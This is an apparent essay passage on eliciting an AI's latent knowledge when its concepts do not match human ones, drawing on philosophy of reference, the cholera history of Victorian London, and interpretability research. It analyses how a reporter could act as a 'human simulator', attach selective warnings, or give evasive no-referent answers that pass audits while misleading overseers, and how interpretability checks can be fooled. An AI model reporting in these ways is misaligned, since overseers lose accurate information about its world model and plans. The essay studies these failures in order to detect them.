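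A weakness that William Lycan pointed out in 1988 was central to the change. The argument needs a descriptivist theory of reference, like Lewis's. On a causal-historical theory, a word keeps naming whatever its first users attached it to, as long as later users picked it up from earlier ones, even if their description of it is entirely wrong. Lycan preferred this kind of theory, and he was ready to give up large parts of what people say about beliefs while still holding that they had been talking about beliefs all along. So two philosophers could accept the same neuroscience and still disagree about whether beliefs exist, simply because they held different theories of reference.

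Stich and Michael Bishop added in 1998 that even the right theory of reference wouldn't be enough, because one would still have to get from "'belief' refers to nothing" to "there are no beliefs". That step is trivial if "refers" means only that "belief" refers to beliefs, if there are any, but then one has to know whether there are beliefs before one can say whether the word refers. If "refers" instead means standing in some particular causal relation, the absence of that relation is a fact about the word, and one still has to show why it follows that there are no beliefs.

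In *Against Arguments from Reference* (2009), Mallon, Machery, Nichols and Stich argue that philosophers should abandon this kind of inference. Philosophers usually test a theory of reference against people's judgements about imagined cases. In one of Saul Kripke's cases, a man named John has heard only one thing about the logician Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In the story, however, a man called Schmidt proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. Kripke thought it obvious that when John says "Gödel" he is talking about the thief rather than Schmidt, which counts against descriptivism.

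In 2004 the same group gave versions of the story to students in the United States and Hong Kong. Most of the Americans agreed with Kripke, and most of the Hong Kong students did not. But up to 45 per cent of the Americans gave the descriptivist answer to one version, and over 30 per cent of the Hong Kong students gave Kripke's answer to some versions.

Mallon and colleagues consider three ways philosophers could proceed. They could give up theories of reference, along with the arguments based on them. They could choose a theory because they like its consequences, but then the theory couldn't independently support those consequences. Or they could say that words refer differently for people with different intuitions. Then Alice could truly say "beliefs exist" and Bob could truly say "beliefs don't exist" without disagreeing. Hardly anyone knows what intuitions they would have across all the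 relevant cases, so hardly anyone would know when they were disagreeing with someone. A reporter that adopted this last option would have to test its user's intuitions with many thought experiments before it could answer even an ordinary question, such as whether her neighbour wants a dog.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The stories were about a person's name, and Mallon and colleagues say that researchers still need to test other kinds of word. Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson (2012), in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, object that such experiments hardly bear on the choice between the two theories, which they think requires quite different data. Andow, in *Intuitions, Disagreement and Referential Pluralism*, argues that philosophers can keep relying on intuitions that vary without having to accept that words refer differently for different people.

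A reply based on the method of explication seems to me stronger than either, because it works even if intuitions vary as much as Mallon and colleagues fear.

Explicating a vague notion means openly replacing it with a more exact one that suits a stated purpose. Developers could stipulate, for example, that a concept refers if something in the AI's world model supports most of the predictions people make with it. An argument like Churchland's can then proceed under that standard. But the conclusion "there are no beliefs" would depend partly on how someone chose to define "refers", so an honest AI would have to disclose the standard along with the conclusion.

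Many denials of existence don't need a theory of reference. Chemists can agree that burning things don't all give off a common substance, which is a claim about fires, while historians argue about what the word "phlogiston" referred to. Lewowicz (2009), in *The Purloined Referent*, maintains that it referred to fire matter, which Lavoisier kept and renamed caloric. Modern physics has no caloric either, so even if she is right, chemists should not expect a burning log to give off phlogiston.

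### Cases with no answer

Whether every case has an answer also matters to engineers who want a safety guarantee. In 2022 alignment researchers argued about this in connection with automated ontology identification, a procedure that would take an AI's internal computations and people's answers in a limited set of easy cases, and return a reporter that answers yes or no. The reporter must never wrongly output "yes", though it may wrongly output "no". It must also correctly output "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

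These demands are stronger than they look because the engineers can apply them repeatedly. Let B₀ be the easy cases in which people answer "yes", and B₁ the cases in which the new reporter does. Neither contains a false "yes", so their union B₀ ∪ B₁ doesn't either. The engineers can add the new cases to the easy set and run the procedure again. If they can always find an AI whose computations are useful for the next step, the process stops only when there are no cases left, so a few easy answers would determine how a human concept applies in every case.

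The researchers suspect that no such procedure can exist, though they haven't proved it. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs all work, but it can't live on any food on earth, so it starves. A mirror-image diamond, however, is still a good diamond. The cases differ because people want different things from dogs and diamonds, and the easy answers contained no information about that. The researchers also doubt that they can avoid the problem by denying that every case has a true answer, because they don't see what a safety guarantee would then mean.

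Their critics reply that the true function needn't cover every case. If somebody takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, people can leave undefined whether the same diamond is in the vault, and the reporter can output "ambiguous". An AI choosing a plan can prefer one that leaves the diamond clearly safe.

The critics are right about the logic. We can divide the cases into those where the answer is "yes", those where it is "no" and those where it is undefined. "Never say 'yes' outside the first group" is a clear demand, and repeating the procedure can at most get the reporter to say "yes" to every case in that group. One critic also pointed out that the argument excluded ambiguous cases from the start, so it can't show that the reporter would end up deciding them.

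But the reporter still has to identify where the first group ends. The mirror-image dog lies close to that edge, and a reporter with no information about why people keep dogs could easily put it on the wrong side. Allowing "ambiguous" means the reporter doesn't have to give a verdict on every case, but it still needs some information about human purposes. It can err on the side of caution, since saying "ambiguous" too often only makes it less useful. Engineers would also have to phrase their questions carefully, because under this guarantee they could rely on a "yes" to "Is the diamond safe?" but not on a "no" to "Has anyone tampered with it?"

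"Ambiguous" also differs from a no-referent answer. The word "diamond" still refers to all the other diamonds, and only this case is undecided.

### What the reporter may say on each view

If there are facts about reference, they can rule out some replies. When Priestley's assistant asks about the gas in the jar, "there is no such thing as dephlogisticated air" is false, so an honest AI can't say it. The approximate answer is true, though it may need a flag to keep him from concluding too much. When the chemist asks about the phlogiston in his log, no direct answer is true in his sense of the word, even with a flag, so an honest AI has to give the no-referent answer. An AI that isn't sure which case applies should say that it is unsure whether the word refers to anything, so that nobody thinks it is unsure about the log.

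On Field's view, the approximate answer is honest wherever the candidate referents agree. Where they disagree, only a flagged answer that names them is accurate. The no-referent answer would be wrong even there, because "mass" has two candidate referents.

If no theory of reference can be trusted, honesty neither requires nor forbids saying that a concept refers to nothing. The AI can still deny particular claims about the world, and it can also report which parts of the concept role are filled without saying whether the concept refers. It might tell the host, "Something in the room made your guests ill together. You couldn't have seen it. It didn't come from the rubbish, and getting rid of the smell won't stop it." These statements give the rows of the scoring table without the weights or the total, so the inspector and the host can both accept them even if they would weigh the rows differently.

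The host may still want a "yes" or a "no", and the AI has to decide which parts of the role are worth mentioning. The words in the list also have to be sound. "Rubbish" and "ill" are safe enough, but belief is harder to break down this way, because people explain it in terms of desire, fear and other concepts that would also fail to refer if Churchland were right. If asked whether a woman believes that the bridge is safe, the AI would have to describe what she does instead, for example that she walks across it every morning but gets out of the car when her husband drives over it.

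## How each policy can hide a mismatch

Ideally, a reporter would say which parts of a concept role are filled, but engineers have to train it to do this, and they can judge it only by answers they can check. Under each of the three policies, a reporter can pass those checks and still hide a mismatch. The approximate answer is the easiest to abuse because nothing in it indicates a mismatch.

### The candidate that always scores best

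To give approximate answers, a reporter needs some measure of which function of the world model comes nearest to the human concept. Agreement with people is the obvious one. Engineers collect cases in which people have already answered the question, and for each candidate function f they compute

d(f) = the share of checked cases in which f differs from the human answer.

Suppose a panel of Victorian physicians has judged whether miasma was present in 100 outbreaks. Contagion agrees with the panel on 85 of them and odour compounds on 80. A good world model predicts physicians' judgments as well as germs, so it offers another candidate, h, which is what the panel would conclude from the evidence it saw. Apart from prediction errors, d(h) is zero, the lowest possible value. A reporter that chooses the nearest approximant by this measure will therefore choose h, the human's own belief, which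 makes it a human simulator.

With the diamond, engineers can at least force a tie by training only on scenes whose labels they are sure of. They can't do this for miasma, because to throw out the outbreaks that the physicians got wrong, they would have to know what "miasma" refers to, which the measure was supposed to settle.

When two reporters score equally well, training may well favour the simpler one. Let S′ be the set of situations that the AI's model distinguishes and S the set that a person can conceive of. The direct translator needs a map c from S′ to S. The human simulator needs only the person's prior beliefs and their idea of how each situation looks on camera. If people's world model is fairly simple, that model could take less to specify than c, which has to connect two vocabularies that developed separately.

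Nobody knows which policy is shorter for a real system. The map c might save as much length as it adds, since c and the AI's own model together largely determine the person's model. But a worse mismatch probably favors the simulator, because c then has to contain more exceptions, while a description of what people believe gets no longer.

### Two theorems about feedback

Friedl and colleagues proved two results about this danger. Their definition of honesty requires an AI to give the answer it considers most probable. In their setting, an evaluator forms a best guess about a variable Y from what it can observe, and the AI scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An agent is robustly capable if it scores as high as possible under every distribution of circumstances being considered. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always answers with the evaluator's best guess. The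 human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

Theorem 5.1 says that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, and so is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict E differs from the most probable truth:

argmax Pr(E = y | observations) ≠ argmax Pr(Y = y | observations).

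If an engineer mislabels one piece of code in fifty at random, an agent can't learn to predict her mistakes, because the correct label is still the best guess about what she will say. But if she always misses one kind of bug, the agent can learn to miss it too.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof constructs two objectives, one that rewards the most probable truth and one that rewards whatever the evaluator believes. Both favour the same answers in every training case, so an agent that pursues the second gets the maximum reward in training. It starts giving dishonest answers when the evaluator makes mistakes.

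The first theorem holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, provided that the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. The second condition excludes most reporters anyone would want, since people act on what a reporter tells them. Both theorems also assume an evaluator that reasons from a correct model of the world, which Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic. Theorem 5.2 shows that feedback on answers can't guarantee honesty, but not how often training would go wrong. It doesn't apply to engineers who can look inside two agents and prefer one of them, because their strategy is no longer indifferent.

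Neither theorem needs an ontology mismatch, but a mismatch makes the first theorem's premise very easy to satisfy. If "miasma" means contagion, the physicians make learnable mistakes about houses that smell foul but contain no infection. If it means odour compounds, they make learnable mistakes about outbreaks in clean houses. Whichever function of the better model counts as the truth, an AI can predict how the physicians' verdicts will differ from it.

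### Why some map always fits

Engineers might forbid the reporter from using any part of the world model that predicts people. They could then hope that any function of the remaining variables that reproduces the human answers is a genuine translation.

The fact that some function of the world model's internal state fits the checked answers is no evidence about what the states represent. Suppose there are ten checked cases, with the world model in a different internal state in each. Ten yes-or-no questions can be answered in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and for every one of them some function of the internal state gives exactly those answers, even if it is only a lookup table.

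Philosophers met this problem before there were neural networks. Bertrand Russell held in 1927 that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related. The mathematician Max Newman objected a year later that any collection with enough members has relations that give it the required structure, so if Russell were right, science would tell us little more than how many things there are. Hilary Putnam later made a similar argument about reference. He showed how to reinterpret "cat" and "mat" so that they refer to cherries and trees in some circumstances, without changing the circumstances in which "a cat is on a mat" is true. If an interpretation only has to make our sentences true, it can assign almost anything to our words.

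Training a reporter on human answers amounts to searching for an interpretation of the world model's internal states that makes those answers true. The intended interpretation links "diamond" to the model's representation of diamonds. Others link it to the representation of eggs and reinterpret the remaining words so that the answers stay true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true of some structure, and logicians know how to construct one. A reporter could therefore predict what the person will say, construct an interpretation that makes it true, and still meet the literal definition of translating.

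Such a reporter can always find something in the model that roughly fits the concept. If a chemist in 1770 with consistent beliefs about phlogiston asked for its weight, the reporter could give an answer that is "true" under some dictionary between the chemist's concepts and the model's. So to tell an approximate reduction from a partial elimination, engineers have to ask how hard it was to make something in the model fit, not just whether something does.

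### Restrictions that restore content

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, use a stricter test called causal abstraction. They hypothesize that the network follows some algorithm with an intermediate variable. They then run the network on one input, but replace the part of its internal state that supposedly encodes the variable with the same part from a run on another input. If the output changes as it would in the algorithm, the hypothesis passes. An alignment map φ specifies which part to replace. The researchers use φ to convert the internal state into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back with the inverse of φ.

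Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if φ can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task passes with any network:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different internal states at every layer.
- At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
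- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Their experiments went further by dropping the last assumption. In one task, two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango, Kristi gives it away, and a language model has to say who received it. The researchers found maps that passed every test even on models that still had random weights and could not do the task.

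Two restrictions made the score somewhat more informative. With linear maps, it came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and it rose roughly as that model learned the task. A flexible map that had passed on one set of names did badly when tested on different names. A map is therefore better evidence if it has a simple form and still works on cases that weren't used to find it.

How simple the form should be is a matter of dispute. Neuroscientists also rely on linear maps between brains and models, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a paper on causal abstraction from 2025, notes complaints that these are too permissive and complaints that they are too restrictive. It knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.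 (Both could be right, because a network can encode something without using it.)

Even a linear map can make a model appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly, and add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but connects to nothing. For example, suppose this neuron is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, while another direction in the model is −1 for singular and 1 for plural and controls the verb. "The man next to the counter" gives the pair (−2, −1), and "the woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). Let the map's coordinate be the sum of the two values, which is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. To swap in the woman's coordinate, an experimenter moves the man's state along the diagonal until its sum is 1, which adds 2 to each value and gives (0,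 1). The second value has changed from singular to plural, so the model writes "are", and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it chooses verbs by gender.

The researchers call this a parasite feature. They found these features in trained language models, in tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps barely more flexible than rotations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network a variable is represented.

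Other restrictions come from philosophy. David Lewis answered Putnam in 1984 by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, and that an interpretation has to favour the natural ones. For a reporter, this could mean preferring variables that the world model uses for many different predictions over ones that only the reporter's dictionary picks out. What a name refers to also depends partly on how people introduced it, so engineers could use history too. If they interpret the network while it is training, they may see a representation of diamonds appear when diamonds first enter the data, and can then follow it. This would take a lot of resources, but it could also help with defective concepts. If only a representation of what Victorians believed appears when miasma first enters the data, that is some evidence that nothing else in the model fills the role.

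### What a search selects

The host now asks an AI to design a new dining room and will build whichever design has the lowest reported miasma. The reporter's approximation of miasma depends mostly on contagion and slightly on odour. Sealing the windows and fitting charcoal filters lowers the reported miasma but leaves the guests breathing one another's air all evening.

Designs like this may be rare. But if 1 per cent of plans exploit the mismatch, the probability that at least one of N independent plans does so is

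1 − 0.99ᴺ.

For 1,000 plans, this is 0.99996. It passes one half at 69 plans. (If the plans are variations on one idea, they aren't independent, and the search may find many such plans or none.)

The presence of one bad plan in a thousand would hardly matter if the host chose at random. He chooses the plan with the best report, though, and exploiting the mismatch is a way to get a good report. Suppose every plan that exploits it earns the top mark, and an ordinary plan does so with probability q. The share of top-marked plans that exploit the mismatch is then

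0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99q).

If q is 1 in 100, about half of the top-marked plans are bad. If the task is harder and q is 1 in 1,000, 91 per cent are bad, even though the reporter still judges about 99 plans in 100 correctly. So an error rate measured on ordinary plans is a poor guide to the plan that gets chosen, and the problem gets worse as good plans get rarer.

An auditor who checks 20 of the 1,000 plans at random has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing a bad one, so she should spend her time on the plan the search selects. She should also keep her checks out of the search, because a plan selected partly for passing them may still be bad.

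### Tools that put internal activity into words

Engineers can also try to read a world model more directly. A language model works internally with long lists of numbers called activations, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Several tools use a second language model to put these activations into words. Such tools are the closest thing yet to a working reporter, and researchers have begun to measure how much of the tools' output comes from the activations.

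In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activations given as input. These oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests. These results show that the oracles are useful, but an oracle can score well without extracting anything from the activations that the original text doesn't already reveal.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this with older tools. The target model processed a text about a subject, such as the United States, and the tool had to state a fact about that subject, such as its currency. With a Llama model, a tool trained to read activations averaged 64 per cent over six kinds of question, and the same Llama model also averaged 64 per cent when given only the text. With a Ministral model, the tool scored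 61 per cent, while the model scored 68 per cent from the text alone. A second tool, which needs no training, did much worse.

They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as the trained tool on most kinds of question, so the tool could be recovering the text and then answering from general knowledge. In another experiment, they gave the second model knowledge that the target lacked. It then made up answers from its own knowledge, although nothing in the target's activations supported them. A human simulator does much the same, but it answers from the human's beliefs.

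Later oracles are better, but they still invent things. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce two faults: made-up details and answers too vague to be wrong. Reducing one can worsen the other. New training questions made the oracle more specific, but at first it also made more false claims. Further changes raised its score for avoiding unsupported details from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. Its specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, on a scale where guessing earns 0, so much of what it wrote was probably still filler.

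There is also evidence that oracles read activations. One task was to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given activations from the last 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), the original oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5, more than the model itself scored when it answered the same question from the full text. On another task, the oracle had to say whether a model was telling a user what he wanted to hear. It was right only half the time, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But it had picked up information that its answers didn't show, since its internal preference for "Yes" over "No" ranked the cases much better, with a score of 0.83 where guessing gives 0.5.

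Repeating the question helps identify reliable answers. When the oracle had to name a secret word from a model's activations, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Bauer and colleagues then took ten answers for each item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. The agreed answers were right 94.3 per cent of the time, but only 19.4 per cent of items qualified, so the method produced a correct word for about 18 per cent of all items. An auditor might accept fewer answers in exchange for higher accuracy. But ten samples from one oracle share its biases, and a human simulator would give the same answer every time.

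*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that seems to avoid the problem of labels. One model describes an activation in words, a second reconstructs the activation from the description, and training rewards accuracy in the reconstruction. A description full of filler should make reconstruction harder.

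*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that this isn't enough. The method starts from another AI's guesses about what the model might be thinking, and the experimenters varied those guesses. The tools coped fairly well with irrelevant statements. But when training began from wholly implausible statements, a tool reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. This is a practical example of Putnam's argument, because the two models were in effect using the words as a code that carried the information without meaning what an English reader would take it to mean.

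### Checking an approximate answer

An auditor who suspects she is dealing with a human simulator can stage the same theft three times and vary how visible it is. She leaves a perfect fake the first time, a slightly scratched one the second, and one whose colour is plainly wrong the third. A direct translator reports the diamond as gone every time. A human simulator reports it as safe the first time and gone the third, because its answer changes at the point where a person would notice. This check covers only the kinds of tampering she can stage, which is a serious limit against an AI that knows better ones.

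When a concept has several candidate meanings, she can also ask the reporter linked questions. If it says that miasma caused the illness and that miasma comes from rubbish, it should not deny that something from the rubbish caused the illness.

If she has access to the world model, she can change the variable the answer is supposed to depend on. When she sets the infectious guest to "healthy", the report of miasma should change to "no", and the model should also predict fewer illnesses. If only the report changes, the reporter uses the variable but the AI's predictions don't depend on it. Parasite features can pass a test like this, so she also needs controls. She can repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, where success would show that her map is too flexible. She can also repeat it on cases she didn't use to find the map.

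Checks against observable consequences are the hardest to fake, because people can see whether the answers were right. The host can ask who will be ill after the next dinner if he clears the rubbish away. A human simulator predicts what he would predict, that everyone will be well, and a week later he finds out that this was wrong. However, a reporter might still pass these checks by predicting accurately whenever people will find out the truth and simulating them otherwise. If engineers reward success on the checks, the checks become part of training and Theorem 5.2 applies again.

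The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a check that doesn't depend on translation. Researchers would study what normally leads the model to predict a diamond on the screen, and raise an alarm when something else, such as tampering with the cameras, leads to the same prediction. Such an alarm might distinguish the poisoner from the infectious guest without anyone having to decide what "miasma" refers to. It would also go off for harmless novelties, and an auditor would still have to find out what triggered it.

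### Warnings that carry no information

A reporter that gives flagged answers admits that mismatches exist, but it can still hide a particular one. The crude way to do this is to attach the same warning to every answer. Suppose 10 per cent of answers involve a mismatch that matters. Someone who reads the warning carefully should still put the chance of such a mismatch at 10 per cent, so she has learned nothing from it.

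Selective warnings are more dangerous. Let a reporter flag nine in ten of the mismatches that matter and one in twenty of the other answers. After an answer with no flag, the chance of a mismatch that matters is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.012.

People who have seen this record will rightly relax when there is no flag. But if the one mismatch in ten that the reporter leaves out is always the one its plan exploits, their trust will be misplaced whenever the plan exploits a mismatch. They would be safer with no flags at all, because they would keep the 10 per cent in mind. Search makes this worse even if nobody intends to deceive, because if people prefer plans whose reports contain no warnings, it will pass over the flagged mismatches and find the unflagged ones.

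One remedy is to require flags by a mechanical rule instead of leaving them to the reporter's judgement. The rule would evaluate the answer under each way people might later refine the concept, and require a flag whenever the results differ. For example, the word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which chemists didn't distinguish until 1863. Suppose an AI in 1763 guards a lump of jadeite and plans to convert it chemically into nephrite. Without the rule, it would answer "Is the jade still there?" with a plain "yes", and the owner couldn't know that he needed to ask anything else. The rule requires a flag because the answer is "yes" if "jade" means either mineral and "no" if it means jadeite alone. An auditor can verify that the reporter followed the rule, but she has no independent way to know whether its list of refinements was complete, so a reporter could still hide a mismatch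 by leaving one out.

Uniform warnings are easy to catch. The auditor asks for the length of a rod at the earth's orbital speed and again at six tenths of the speed of light. If the AI gives the same warning both times, the warning is useless because it doesn't distinguish a negligible mismatch from a large one. To catch selective warnings, she can ask about the same physical situation twice, once as part of a plan the AI has proposed and once as an exercise with nothing at stake. A warning that appears only in the exercise strongly suggests that the AI leaves out warnings that could count against its plan.

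She can also remove the mismatch and check whether the flag disappears. If she alters the world model so that the illness does come from the rubbish, the reporter should stop warning the host that clearing the rubbish won't help. A useful flag also makes a prediction that can turn out to be wrong, such as "Clearing away the rubbish won't protect anyone next week", so the host can record how often such warnings come true. The host can't test "this term may not match modern scientific understanding" in this way, because nothing that happens at a dinner could count against it.

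### A way round an awkward question

Suppose a screen now stands in front of the vault camera's lens, and the operators ask their AI whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The AI replies that the question has no answer, because tampering presupposes an intended use and its world model contains only fields and particles. The reply may have some philosophical merit, but it keeps the operators from learning about the screen.

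Training can encourage this without anyone meaning it to. Suppose graders give 1 point for a right answer, take away 3 for a wrong one, and give 0 for a no-referent answer because they can't tell whether it is justified. A reporter that gives its best answer with probability p of being marked right expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points, which is negative if p is below 0.75. It then does better to say that the concept refers to nothing. In this way "I'm not sure" turns into "there is nothing to be sure about", and the person loses the information that another expert, or a better camera, could settle the matter. If graders give credit for no-referent answers that they find convincing, a human simulator will learn to give them wherever people would be convinced.

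A claim that a concept does or doesn't refer is usually about the concept itself, so it should hold for easy questions as well as awkward ones. The auditor can ask on a quiet day whether the camera is free from tampering, and also ask about an old break-in that everyone knows about. If the reporter answers "yes" both times, it has been using the concept all along and needs a special reason to drop it now. A word may refer on one occasion and not on another, as with "dephlogisticated air", but the reporter should then be able to say what differs between the occasions.

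Next, she can look for a variable in the world model that does what tampering is supposed to do. When she changes it, the predicted footage should no longer match the predicted contents of the room, and the model should predict that a technician who opens the housing will find something out of place. If a simple map identifies such a variable and keeps working on new cases, the claim that nothing fills the role is false. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the model might represent tampering in a form that her maps can't capture.

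An honest no-referent answer also has consequences that people can observe. An AI that tells a chemist there is no phlogiston can add that if he burns a metal in a sealed vessel, the contents will weigh the same afterwards, and the metal will have gained the weight that the air lost. He can test both predictions. Similarly, even if there is no such thing as tampering, the AI should be able to predict whether a visitor who walks into the vault tomorrow morning will appear on the screen, and the operators can check by sending one in.

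## What people do with each kind of answer

Even if the auditor's checks all come out well and the reporter follows its policy honestly, its answer can lead people to make a bad decision, as it did when the host bought incense. We can therefore also compare the policies by the decisions people make after each kind of answer.

### When each answer costs least

Let p be the probability that the human concept and the machine's approximation of it lead to different actions in the decision at hand. Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of 100, in whatever units the person cares about. Someone who gets an approximate answer acts on his own concept, so his expected loss is 100p. Suppose reading a flag adds a loss of 2 but prevents half the wrong actions. His expected loss is then 2 + 50p. After a no-referent answer he goes back to guessing, and if 30 per cent of his guesses are wrong, his expected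 loss is 30 regardless of p.

The flagged answer has a lower expected loss than the plain approximate answer when 2 + 50p < 100p, or p > 0.04. It has a lower expected loss than the no-referent answer when 2 + 50p < 30, or p < 0.56. The plain approximate answer is therefore best when p is below 0.04, the flagged answer when p is between 0.04 and 0.56, and the no-referent answer when p is above 0.56.

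These costs are invented, so how the limits move matters more than where they are. Let C be the cost of a wrong action, k the cost of reading the flag, r the share of wrong actions that the flag prevents, and g the share of guesses that are wrong. As long as the flag is best somewhere, the limits are

p₁ = k / (rC) and p₂ = (gC − k) / ((1 − r)C).

| Change to the example | Approximate answer best below | No-referent answer best above |
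|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Flag prevents a quarter of wrong actions | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Flag prevents three quarters of them | 0.03 | never |
| Flag costs 10 to read | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 per cent of guesses are wrong | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Wrong action costs 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.60 |
| Flag also puts off 1 in 20 people who would have acted rightly | 0.13 | 0.51 |

When the stakes are high, the plain answer is rarely the best choice, because even a small chance of a serious mistake justifies two sentences. But a flag that is tedious enough is never the best choice. At p = 0.3, the other two answers each have a loss of 30 and the flag has a loss of k + 15, so the flag is no better than the others once k reaches 15.

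The cost of 30 also assumes that the AI says only that the term has no referent. The better reply to the chemist was that there is no phlogiston but the log will burn if he lights it, which leaves him little to guess. If such a reply cut wrong guesses to 10 per cent and took as long to read as the flag, its cost would be 12, and it would be better than the flag whenever p was above 0.20.

The hardest number to supply is p. Each decision has its own p, even when the concept is the same, and p is higher when a search picked the plan because its report was good. For example, Victorian London made two decisions about the same filth, and p was very different for each.

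### Where the filth went

Officials who believed in miasma wanted waste out of people's homes, and much of what they did was worthwhile. *Edwin Chadwick*, a review of the reformer's career, credits his work with leading to the Public Health Act of 1848, which laid the groundwork for sewers and clean water supplies. Germ theory would also have justified removing the waste, because in the crowded rooms of the poor, families ate and slept beside the sick and got infected matter on their hands from the bedding. So p was close to zero for the decision whether to clear such a room.

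According to *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities, 1831–1866*, miasma theory made removing waste the priority, and at first this meant flushing it into rivers and polluting the water. Chadwick called the harm from this pollution "almost inappreciable" compared with the ill health caused by keeping filth in crowded districts. A surveyor quoted by The Victorian Web reported that by February 1849 workers had flushed more than 290 miles of London's sewers. They had removed about 79,483 cubic yards (61,000 cubic metres) of deposit, and nearly all of it went into the Thames.

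Londoners drank from the Thames, so on germ theory it was about the worst place available for sewage, while on miasma theory it was a good one because the river carried the smell away from the houses. For this decision, p was therefore close to one. *Eradicating the germs of pauperism*, a history of the sanitary movement, concludes that discharging the sewage there worsened the spread of cholera. The disease returned in 1848–49, 1853–54 and 1866.

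### Two water companies in the same streets

John Snow found a way to separate the effects of water and air. Two companies had once competed for customers in south London and laid pipes down the same streets, so neighbouring houses often had different suppliers. Between the epidemics of 1849 and 1853, the Lambeth Company moved its intake upriver to Thames Ditton, beyond London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company kept pumping from Battersea. About 300,000 people of all classes therefore breathed the same air but drank different water.

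*Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856) describes how Snow traced which company supplied water to the houses where people had caught fatal cholera in 1854. He asked for evidence, such as a receipt for the water rate, instead of relying on what residents told him. He also tested the water for salt, because the tide was bringing sea water up to Battersea that summer. The Southwark and Vauxhall water had nearly 40 grains of salt per gallon, and the Lambeth water had less than one.

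| Period in 1854 | Deaths per 100,000, Southwark and Vauxhall | Deaths per 100,000, Lambeth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four weeks | 107 | 8 | 13 |
| Next three weeks | 367 | 48 | 8 |
| Last ten weeks | 916 | 180 | 5 |

The ratio fell as the epidemic went on, probably because the disease was also passing from person to person. These totals include districts that only the Southwark and Vauxhall Company supplied, which weakens the claim that only the water differed. But Snow checked every death himself in 21 sub-districts, most of which had both companies' pipes, and the rates there over the first seven weeks were still about 47 and 7 per 10,000.

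An official inquiry found a smaller difference between the two companies. Snow put the death rates for the whole epidemic at 160 per 10,000 for Southwark and Vauxhall customers and 27 for the other company's, while the official figures were 125 and 37. The officials had matched lists of deaths against lists of customers, and Snow objected that many houses had no number, or one that kept changing. Since far more of the dead were Southwark and Vauxhall customers, most errors would move a death from that company to the other. His objection is sound, since assigning one death in twenty to the wrong company would make a true ratio of 6 to 1 look like about 4 to 1.

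Snow's strongest comparison against miasma was between districts. Parts of Lambeth and Waterloo by the river were crowded, dirty and very poor, but most of their water came from Thames Ditton and few people died. Clapham and Battersea were thinly populated and fairly well-off, but they drank the Southwark and Vauxhall water and had a very high death rate. An official who ranked these places by smell would have sent help to the wrong ones.

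### What the officials could have been told

Imagine that in 1848 the officials have an AI that knows how cholera spreads, and they ask it, "Will flushing the sewers clear the miasma from these streets?" An approximate answer is "yes", since the infected waste will leave the streets. Christiano and colleagues lean towards "yes" when people only want an outbreak explained, but these officials are about to choose where to put the sewage. They would have flushed the sewers into the river without the AI, but its answer would have made them more confident in doing so.

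A flagged answer might be, "Yes, but what makes people ill is in the waste of the sick, and it spreads mainly through drinking water. If you flush the waste into the Thames, people who drink from the river below Teddington will die." The officials could still have emptied the houses, but they would have had a reason to send the waste elsewhere, or at least to make the water companies move their intakes first. Even a very long flag would have been justified, because about 3,500 fewer of the Southwark and Vauxhall Company's customers would have died in 1854 if their death rate had matched the Lambeth rate.

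The wording of the flag would have mattered, because the shorter "Dirty water causes cholera" is also an approximation. Snow noted that a cesspool had leaked into the Broad Street well for months while hundreds of people drank from it, and only scattered cases occurred nearby. Then somebody who used the privy above that cesspool caught cholera, and more than 500 people fell ill within two or three days. An official who had heard only about dirty water could have tested the well before the outbreak, found it filthy but its drinkers healthy, and decided that the AI was wrong.

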